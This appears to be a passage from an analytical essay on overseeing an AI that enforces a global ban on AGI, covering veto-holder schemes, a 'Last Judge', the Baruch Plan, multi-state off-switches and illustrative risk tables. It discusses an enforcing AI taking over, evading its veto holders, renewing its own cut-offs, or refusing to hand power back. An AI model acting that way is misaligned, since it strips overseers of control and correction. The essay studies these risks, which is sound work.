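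The rule also does little to protect minorities. If the AI proposed to cut off the internet in a country of 5 million people, all of them might object and still make up less than 0.1 per cent of humanity. Everyone else might not care enough to oppose it.

The AI's makers could at least test its predictions of how people would react to its raids. After each raid, they could show a random sample of people two accounts, one by the AI and one by the target's lawyers, and compare the reactions with the predictions. This would catch careless or dishonest predictions, but only for raids the makers knew about.

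### The Last Judge

Years before the Nanny, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a superintelligence that would make a much more ambitious prediction. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later described this as something to do only if you are extremely confident that you can align an AI with complicated goals.

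Yudkowsky proposed that the AI count objections it predicts people will make: "If we predictably scream later, the rules change now." He also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Before he finished the essay, he began to worry that building such a rule into the first version could make that version too hard to replace.

Yudkowsky considered adding a "Last Judge" in case the whole prediction was wrong. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded to look at the predicted outcome before the launch and approve or reject it. The judge could stop the AI but not steer it towards a future they liked. After a rejection, the programmers could try a different design, but he thought they should have only about three attempts, because anyone who can keep rejecting futures until a pleasing one comes up is in effect choosing the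 future.

Yudkowsky didn't commit to a Last Judge. He thought the theory might turn out to require one and that a judge would be difficult to set up safely. He also asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Americans of 1800, shown the America of 2000, might have been horrified by interracial marriage, and a judge today could reject a good future for similar reasons.

The Last Judge can veto only the launch, because Yudkowsky expected a point after which the AI could no longer be stopped. Such a judge might catch a badly drafted mandate before an enforcing AI began work, but couldn't respond to anything the AI did five years later. The judge would also have to rely on a forecast made by the AI under review.

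*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* examines a version that gives the switch to an extrapolated model of a person, a prediction of what that person would become with more knowledge and thought. The model might not share the person's attitudes. For instance, it might know that it isn't human, feel uncomfortable about overruling humans, and so approve a launch that the real person would have stopped if they had understood it.

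The essay also describes how sensible people might disable the switch because it kept stopping the launch and they had decided it was faulty, especially if they feared a rival team was about to launch something worse. The owners of an enforcing AI would feel the same pressure if a human judge kept blocking raids while intelligence reports described a hidden project close to success. The essay compares relying on a Last Judge to driving recklessly because you are wearing a seat belt, though it doesn't reject the idea of having one.

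### How many holders should have to object

One judge can be mistaken or corrupt, so the AI's makers might prefer several. Suppose five veto holders review every raid that an enforcing AI proposes. Each decides independently, objecting to 10 per cent of justified raids and 60 per cent of wrongful ones.

If any one of the five people can block a raid, a justified raid goes ahead only when all five accept it. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so they block 41 per cent of justified raids. A wrongful raid goes ahead only when all five fail to object, which has a chance of 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. Requiring more than one objection to block a raid would block fewer raids of both kinds.

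| Objections needed to block a raid | Justified raids blocked | Wrongful raids stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99% |
| 2 | 8% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 8% |

The best number of objections to require for blocking a raid depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose it proposes 1,000 raids, of which 50 are wrongful. If one objection is enough, the holders block 389 justified raids and will probably stop every wrongful one. If they need two objections, they block 77 justified raids and let about 4 wrongful ones through. With three, the figures are 8 and 16. Two seems a reasonable compromise for raids on ordinary data centres. For an attack that could start a war, one objection should probably be enough to block it.

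Alliances change these results. Suppose three of the five holders are allies who always vote together. If blocking a raid takes three objections, the allies alone decide, and the chances are the same as with a single holder, with 10 per cent of justified raids and 60 per cent of wrongful ones blocked. If a wrongful raid would benefit the allies, they won't object, and the other two holders can't block it. But if one objection were enough, those two would still stop it 84 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4²).

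The veto holders may also all be misled together, because they all rely on the AI's evidence. Suppose that for 30 per cent of wrongful raids, the evidence hides the problem and nobody objects. A single-objection rule would then stop 69 per cent of wrongful raids instead of 99 per cent, and adding more holders could never raise that above 70 per cent. Giving the existing holders their own inspectors would help more than adding a sixth holder.

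The veto holders should therefore come from rival camps, with the people who configure the AI in a minority. The same people needn't hold every veto. Judges could review raids, which call for secrecy and careful attention to evidence. Parliaments could vote on changes to the mandate, since these are much like changes to the law. An off switch has to be held by someone who can guard it, which probably means states.

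### A veto for violators

If states hold vetoes, someone has to decide whether a state can use its veto to protect itself. The United States raised this question in 1946, when it offered to give up its atomic bombs if an international authority took control of all dangerous atomic work. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American offer that June in the speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), and said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

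Baruch had a point, since a power that can veto its own punishment has little reason to keep its promises. But without a veto, a state's fate depends on how the others vote. The authority would have decided by majority, and the United States clearly had the majority, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021). This left the Soviet Union in much the same position as the two holders outside the alliance. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* points out that the plan would also have kept the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately thought Baruch's position on the veto was "unrealistic".

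The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states destroy all atomic weapons within three months, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. He argued that suspending the veto would breach the Charter, and he stalled the American plan with procedural debates until November 1949, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The new old arms control*. By then the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

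On 31 December 1946 the plan won ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that these abstentions amounted to a veto, and according to *The Manhattan Project* the plan was dead by early 1947. The United States could leave the veto out of the plan's rules, but it couldn't make the Soviet Union join. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed anyway, because the two powers mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world.

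They also identify a "hidden U.S. veto". The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage. The United States could therefore have quit halfway, having learned a lot and given up little. A country that hosted an enforcing AI during a trial period would have a similar advantage. Other countries would open their data centres to the AI, and if the trial collapsed, the host could keep both the AI and the information it had gathered.

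Critics at the time, including Dean Acheson and Henry Wallace, thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless. They argued that once a state had broken the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by war. That was true because every great power had its own armed forces. It would be less true if states had handed enforcement to an AI strong enough to overpower them. A veto in the AI's rules might then be an outvoted state's only protection, and a majority blocked by a veto might have no other way to act.

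The later history of the Security Council shows that the effect of a veto depends on what happens if nothing passes. The sanctions it imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date, so any permanent member could keep them going by vetoing their removal. The panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea needed regular renewal, which Russia vetoed in March 2024 after the panel had begun looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. If an enforcing AI's mandate had no end date, any veto holder could keep it running for as long as that holder found it useful, but if the mandate needed regular renewal, any holder with something to hide could end it by vetoing the renewal.

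One compromise is to bar states from voting on their own cases. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force. For an enforcing AI, the rule would have to cover enforcement votes too, and the United States and China would probably refuse to join on those terms.

### Scrutiny and time

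The calculation with five holders assumed that each would catch 60 per cent of wrongful raids. Real officials might catch far fewer. In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers did a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. The computer was usually right, but when it failed to report a problem, the volunteers using it were more likely to miss the problem than those working without it. Some also followed its mistaken advice, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

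There is some evidence that this also happens in war. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had used an AI system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man, although the officers believed the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military disputed the report and said its analysts examined every target independently.

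Officials overseeing an enforcing AI could easily end up in the same position. If it proposed 300 raids in an eight-hour day, they would have 96 seconds for each. They would also know that people would blame them if they blocked a raid and someone then built an AGI, but that they could blame the AI if they approved a wrongful raid. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags to check whether screeners are paying attention. The makers of an enforcing AI could have a separate team write false proposals and mix them with the real ones. An official who approved most of the false ones would need to be given fewer cases or replaced.

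More time would help, and Baruch's speech gave the standard argument against allowing it: "The bomb does not wait upon debate. To delay may be to die." But he also thought a country starting from scratch might need several years to build a bomb, and one that seized an atomic plant might need 12 months, or perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret, so there would usually have been time for a week's debate. A hidden AGI project would probably give some warning too, because training on a small secret cluster would take months. A day spent reviewing the evidence would therefore rarely matter.

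Some cases would be more urgent, for example if somebody had already built an AGI and it was copying itself to other machines. People can make terrible mistakes under such pressure. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British jet for an enemy missile. The battery's crew had very little time to check before they shot it down, killing both airmen. But people can also catch a machine's error. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge a satellite warning of five American missiles. He correctly reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more.

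An enforcing AI could handle urgent cases by taking reversible steps. It might cut a data centre's internet connection immediately, but have to restore it after 24 hours unless the veto holders had confirmed the decision. It would need prior approval to destroy equipment or use force against people. Disconnecting a data centre by mistake could still do serious harm if it served hospitals. The makers would also have to stop the AI from renewing the cut-off every day.

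### Off-switches held by several states

Some proposals for preventing an AI race would move most of the world's advanced chips into a few internationally run sites. Member states could halt dangerous work there with a collective off-switch, and in extreme cases a state could intervene on its own. These proposals target AGI projects, but states could use the same controls on an enforcing AI if it could run only on chips at those sites.

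Such a switch has to work when the AI goes wrong, without making it easy for a member to end the ban for its own benefit. Suppose five states hold the switch and each has a 2 per cent chance every year of wanting to turn the AI off for a bad reason, such as having its own AGI project. If any one state can turn it off, the chance that at least one does so for a bad reason is about 10 per cent a year and 64 per cent over ten years. If three have to agree, and their reasons are independent, the chance falls below 0.01 per cent a year. But three states may be slow to agree in a real emergency, and three allies could keep the AI running because its bad behaviour was aimed at someone else.

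A better arrangement might let any state pause the AI for three days, but require three states to agree to shut it down permanently. If each of the five states could use two pauses a year, the AI would be off for at most 30 days a year. Each pause would give a state time to raise the alarm and present its evidence, while a hidden project that needed months of training would gain little from any one pause.

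The states would also need to decide where to put the AI. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how the American report on which Baruch based his plan had proposed spreading atomic plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain a great advantage if the system broke down. If all of an enforcing AI's computers were in one country, its army could seize them and disconnect the off-switch. Spreading them out would make this harder, but a host country can copy software, unlike plutonium. The states would have to ensure that no single site ever held a complete copy of the AI, and that the AI could not run outside these sites.

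The states would also need to use the off switch regularly. If they turned the AI off for a few days at random times each year, they would find out whether it still obeyed in ordinary conditions, and human inspectors would get practice at doing the AI's job. Otherwise the inspectors would lose their skills and their budgets. The states would then have good reason to fear switching the AI off, and might leave it on even when they could see it doing harm.

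## Is it more dangerous than what it prevents?

Even with good veto holders and an off switch that several states control, an enforcing AI might take over, or somebody might capture it. Those dangers could still be worth accepting if the alternatives were worse. A rough calculation can compare three options over 30 years: letting anyone build AGI, having people enforce a ban, and having an AI enforce it. Nobody has measured the inputs, so their values are illustrative, and the calculation is mainly useful for finding which inputs determine the result.

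### Three options over 30 years

Suppose that without enforcement there is a 2 per cent chance each year that an AGI causes a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. The chance that this happens within 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45.5 per cent.

Human inspectors might cut the yearly chance of extinction to 0.5 per cent, which comes to 14.0 per cent over 30 years. But their organisation would hold a lot of power. If there is also a 0.2 per cent chance each year that somebody uses that power to lock in their own rule, the chance of lock-in over 30 years is 5.8 per cent. If lock-in is half as bad as extinction, this risk is as bad as an additional 2.9 per cent chance of extinction.

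An enforcing AI might catch nearly every project and cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1 per cent a year, or 3.0 per cent over the period. But suppose the AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over, which counts as much as extinction. Suppose also that lock-in has a 0.5 per cent chance each year, because fewer people would be in a position to refuse orders. The lock-in risk adds 7.0 points.

| Option (all figures illustrative) | AGI catastrophe | Takeover by the enforcer | Lock-in, at half weight | Total |
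|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 45.5 | 0 | 0 | 45.5 |
| Human enforcement | 14.0 | 0 | 2.9 | about 17 |
| Enforcing AI | 3.0 | 10 | 7.0 | about 20 |

On these numbers, the enforcing AI is much better than doing nothing and slightly worse than human inspectors. It would match them if its chance of taking over were about 7 per cent.

Adding the risks is an approximation because it counts some futures twice. People whom an AGI has killed can't also live under a tyranny. If the risks are independent and we count only the worst disaster in each future, the totals fall to 16.5 for human enforcement and 18.8 for the AI, so human enforcement still has the lower total. The two totals would be equal at a takeover chance of about 7.5 per cent.

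The calculation leaves out the possible benefits of AGI, which either kind of ban would delay. It also assumes that without enforcement nobody would lock in their rule, although the winner of an uncontrolled race might well do so.

The next table changes one input at a time. Where the yearly danger changes, the inspectors still remove 75 per cent of it and the AI still removes 95 per cent.

| Change (all figures illustrative) | No enforcement | Human enforcement | Enforcing AI |
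|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 16.9 | 19.9 |
| Yearly danger is 0.5% | 14.0 | 6.6 | 17.7 |
| Yearly danger is 5% | 78.5 | 34.3 | 24.2 |
| Inspectors remove only half the danger | 45.5 | 28.9 | 19.9 |
| AI's takeover chance is 3% | 45.5 | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| AI's takeover chance is 30% | 45.5 | 16.9 | 39.9 |
| Lock-in is as bad as extinction | 45.5 | 19.8 | 26.9 |
| Lock-in is a tenth as bad | 45.5 | 14.5 | 14.4 |

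The inspectors would lose their advantage over the AI if they left a yearly danger of just 0.62 per cent instead of 0.5. The AI's advantage over doing nothing would survive larger changes in the figures, but it disappears if AGI is much less dangerous than originally assumed.

The length of the period also matters, because the 10 per cent takeover chance applies once, however long the AI runs, while a longer period gives the AI more danger to prevent. Over 60 years the AI's total is 28.8 and the inspectors' is 31.6. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the catastrophic risks of AI can arise at any stage, including long after the first AGI. If the takeover chance instead recurred every year, at a rate that gave 10 per cent over 30 years, it would reach 19 per cent over 60, and the AI's total would be 37.8.

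### What experts expect

Estimates of how dangerous AI is vary widely. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

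Scher and colleagues quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from current and former employees of AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50 per cent, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

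The table below replaces the 45.5 per cent in the calculation with these estimates and keeps the other illustrative inputs. It treats undated estimates as covering the next 30 years and extends Hubinger's and Williams's estimates to that period at the same yearly rate.

| Estimate | No enforcement | Human enforcement | Enforcing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' median, 5% | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| Researchers' mean, 16.2% | 16 | 7 | 18 |
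| Bengio, 20% | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Hubinger, 10% in ten years | 27 | 10 | 19 |
| Irving, 50% | 50 | 19 | 20 |
| Williams, 70% in three years | nearly 100 | 95 | 56 |

The enforcing AI is better than doing nothing only if the danger without enforcement is above about 18 per cent over the 30 years, and better than the inspectors only if that danger is above about 55 per cent. Below about 4 per cent, doing nothing is the best of the three options. So a typical AI researcher should reject the enforcing AI on these inputs, while someone who agrees with Williams should prefer it even if it is quite likely to take over.

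The estimates deserve little trust as numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record of predicting AGI and that their answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. In surveys about when AI would be able to do all human work, two descriptions of that ability produced median dates more than 69 years apart.

Estimates of the danger also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' mean, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend such an event. The question they answered also described AI development as "unimpeded", which is closer to the case without enforcement. Many of the researchers presumably expected governments to do something, so their figures may be too low for that case.

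AI systems' answers vary much less than people's. When researchers put the same question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. But these models were trained on much the same text, so the similarity of their answers is only weak evidence that the answers are right.

There is even less evidence about the enforcer's chance of taking over, because the surveys cover AI in general. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated a 5 per cent chance that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and raised it to over 10 per cent a year later. That estimate covers every powerful AI that anyone might deploy, so it doesn't give the chance for one machine that starts with robots, cyber weapons and legal authority.

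*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bears on the risk that people would abuse such an AI. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and the centralisation of power was one of the few that they still gave more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm after practical precautions. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, so the result is weak evidence of how likely permanent tyranny is.

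### If one AI is hard to align, so is the other

The table of expert estimates varies the danger from AGI but holds the enforcer's chance of takeover at 10 per cent, which is hard to justify. Someone who expects an AGI to kill everyone usually believes that people don't know how to give a powerful AI the goals they intend. That belief should also raise their estimate of the danger from the enforcer, since it is a powerful AI too. If people do know how, the enforcer is safer, but there is also less danger for it to prevent.

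Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and the danger without enforcement over 30 years is 80 per cent if it is hard and 11 per cent if it is easy. With these illustrative figures, the average danger is still 45.5 per cent.

If alignment is easy, human enforcement totals 5.8 points. The enforcing AI totals 7.6 even if it never takes over, because the extra risk of lock-in outweighs the few catastrophes it prevents. If alignment is hard, human enforcement totals 35.5 and the AI totals 14.5 plus its chance of taking over, so the AI does better only if that chance is below 21 per cent. The enforcing AI is therefore the best choice only if alignment is hard and its makers have still mostly succeeded in aligning it.

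An average takeover chance hides the difference between easy and hard alignment. An average of 10 per cent might mean 1 per cent if alignment is easy and 19 per cent if it is hard. The AI would then narrowly be the best option in the hard case. But if the takeover chance in the hard case is 40 per cent, the AI's total risk there rises to 54.5 per cent, and human enforcement is better in both cases.

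The enforcer's configurers need an AI that obeys them to make their rule permanent. If alignment is so hard that they can't get one, the calculation shouldn't count both takeover and lock-in risk in full. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if people keep building more capable AI without making progress on alignment, the likely result is rule by misaligned AI rather than by an institution that faithfully preserves anyone's values. Removing the lock-in risk altogether would favour the enforcer, raising the takeover chance at which it draws level with the inspectors from 21 to 28 per cent.

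AGI could also be dangerous even if alignment is easy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several routes to catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. These routes include takeover by a misaligned AGI, a group using an obedient AGI to dominate the world, and a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. They argue that the routes depend on quite different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. An enforcer that stopped all AGI projects would therefore prevent some catastrophes that don't depend on misalignment, as well as takeover by a misaligned AGI.

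But it could also cause the war. A state that expected to lose its independence once a rival's enforcing AI was ready would have the same reason to attack as one that feared a rival's AGI. The three-way calculation omits this risk. A 3 per cent chance of such a war would raise the AI's original total from about 20 to 23 if the war were as bad as extinction.

### When a careful builder could do better

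A supporter can reply that alignment might be hard only for people who cut corners. Carlsmith argues that building a powerful AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that does but is still superficially attractive to deploy. A careless company might release the flawed AI, while a careful group might notice the fault and spend another five years fixing it. If the careful group built the AI that stops AGI projects, that AI would then be much less likely to go wrong than the AGI it protects the world from.

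The careful group also has to succeed only once. Suppose ten groups would each build an AGI, and each AGI has an independent 10 per cent chance of taking over. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A single enforcer that kept the others from starting would be safer even if it had the same 10 per cent chance of taking over. But this advantage depends on the projects failing for different reasons. If all ten use the same training method and it has the same hidden flaw, they will probably all fail or all succeed, so the risk from ten is close to the risk from one.

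The reply works only if care makes a real difference to safety. Care helps if the main obstacle is the amount of work required, for example because reliable training takes ten times as many tests. But if nobody understands how to shape an AI's goals at all, a longer project only produces an AI that has been tested more thoroughly and still isn't understood.

The group also needs time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing means giving up some safety for speed, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn of a race to the bottom on safety practices (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A group that builds an enforcing AI to beat a rival's AGI is in that race. Inspectors could give it the years it needs by holding the rival back, but then human enforcement would be working, and the case for replacing it would be weaker.

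Perhaps the most demanding condition is that the group can tell when it has failed. Suppose 40 per cent of carefully built designs are dangerous, and tests catch 90 per cent of the dangerous ones without rejecting any safe ones. A design that passes then has about a 6 per cent chance of being dangerous (0.04 ÷ 0.64), which is just low enough to beat the inspectors in the original calculation. If the tests catch only half of the dangerous designs, the chance rises to 25 per cent, which is too high even in the case where alignment is hard. The group also has to be willing to abandon a design that fails, even after years of work and while it fears a rival.

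Finally, other builders must be unwilling or unable to use the method that worked for the careful group. If the method is cheap and easy to copy, publishing it would remove much of the danger of misaligned AGI without giving anyone control of the world. An enforcer is more useful if the method is slow and expensive, because careless builders would ignore the method. The reply is therefore strongest when a group that isn't in a hurry has a method that is reliable but slow and expensive.

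### How bad lock-in is beside extinction

The weight of one half on lock-in is as much a guess as the probabilities, and philosophers disagree about whether it should be close to zero or above one. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) puts the two outcomes in the same class by defining an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Humanity could lose that potential without going extinct if it stopped developing for good, or if it developed mature technology and used it very badly. Bostrom considers these failures "of comparable seriousness" to extinction.

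One of Bostrom's examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. An AI that enforced its ban forever might be such a regime even if it never hurt anyone, depending on how much technology the ban stopped. If people could still cure diseases and settle other planets, they might lose little, but if the AI had to restrict most computing research, they could lose nearly everything he cares about.

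His argument starts from the number of people who could live in the future. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ people could live full lives on it, and vastly more could if people spread into space. He assumes that a good life adds the same value whenever somebody lives it. On that assumption, the deaths of everyone now alive are a small part of what extinction would destroy. The rest is the value of future lives, and a permanent halt could destroy most of that too.

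The same reasoning makes temporary rule look much less serious. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the time available, and he doesn't count a passing global tyranny as existential. If that is right, the weight should be close to one for a permanent lock-in and close to zero for a temporary one. The half in the calculation could then stand for a 50 per cent chance that the lock-in is permanent. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today would judge differently. An 80-year tyranny would ruin the rest of those people's lives, though most of them would presumably prefer it to being killed.

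In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan warns against playing down lasting tyranny merely because people would survive it, and suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. With the original inputs, the enforcing AI would be worse than doing nothing if lock-in were more than about 2.3 times as bad as extinction.

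Caplan also thinks totalitarian government makes other catastrophes more likely. People under it are afraid to report bad news, because warning of a coming disaster sounds disloyal. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan says such governments can be very effective against a danger they take seriously, if force or massive resources can deal with it. A regime whose power rested on stopping AGI might do that well but miss a pandemic.

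He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one.

Even a 25 per cent risk over 1,000 years is low compared with the figures in the three-way calculation. At a constant yearly rate, it comes to about 0.9 per cent over 30 years, while the calculation gives the enforcing AI 14 per cent. If Caplan's 25 per cent applied to the enforcing AI and his 0.1 per cent to human enforcement, the AI would have a slightly lower total risk, at 13.4 per cent compared with 14.0 per cent for human enforcement.

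Caplan's figures probably don't transfer so easily to an enforcing AI, however. They cover only regimes that last 1,000 years, and most people would consider a much shorter one a disaster. Caplan also thought it very unlikely that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the world, because modern communications would keep it from holding a monopoly for long enough. An enforcing AI would exist to prevent anyone else from catching up, which would remove one of his main reasons for optimism.

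Caplan recommends being slow to act against supposed dangers to humanity, because uniting the world against them could be the greater threat. But he concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. His preference for inaction therefore depends on how likely he thinks the other disasters are. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause, and that it wasn't clear that any of the others, including AI, was a greater threat to his readers' lives than air travel. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate could share all of Caplan's fears about world government and still want strong enforcement.

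Bostrom's view can also support either side. He allows that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. But he also warns that people could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, which could easily increase existential risk overall. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticizes Bostrom's own discussion of global government on these grounds. A commenter on the post replied that Bostrom ties the strength of the case for surveillance to the probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis, and discusses the drawbacks himself.

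### Keeping the choice open

The calculation assumes that governments choose once and keep to their choice for 30 years. In practice, they could start with inspectors and bring in an enforcing AI later. Switching from an enforcing AI to inspectors might be impossible, since the AI or the people who configured it might refuse to hand power back.

This difference matters even if nobody knows which option is better. Suppose governments use inspectors for five years while researchers study whether an enforcing AI would be safe. They then learn that its takeover chance is either 2 per cent or 18 per cent. The two results are equally likely beforehand, so the average is still 10. If the answer is 2, they switch to the AI, and their total over the 30 years is 13.2. If it is 18, they keep the inspectors, and the total is 16.9. The average of these totals is about 15, which is better than relying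 on inspectors throughout and much better than the 19.9 for starting with the AI. These numbers are illustrative too, but starting with inspectors has this advantage whenever the research might change the decision.

Bostrom argues for keeping options open on the broader ground that people may be badly mistaken about what a good future would be. He thinks humanity's ability to recognise what matters and steer towards it is worth preserving and improving. People can act on what they learn if they are able to lift a ban, whereas a permanent ban, even one chosen wisely, commits their descendants to the judgement of the people who wrote it.

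But he doesn't recommend standing still. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could save fuel by hovering but would crash when the fuel ran out. A temporary ban that produced no progress on alignment would likewise leave people facing the same danger when it ended, perhaps with faster chips. The five years of inspection in the example are useful only if alignment research gets done in that time, and some of that research may require experiments that the ban forbids.

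Waiting is also riskier when the danger is greater. If the yearly danger without enforcement were 5 per cent, five years with inspectors would carry a 6.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 1.2 per cent for an enforcing AI that worked as intended. Extinction is as irreversible as anything an enforcing AI could do, so a government that was almost certain of disaster would have a reason not to wait. But it would also need to be confident that its AI was safe, and if it acted in a hurry it would have had little time to check.
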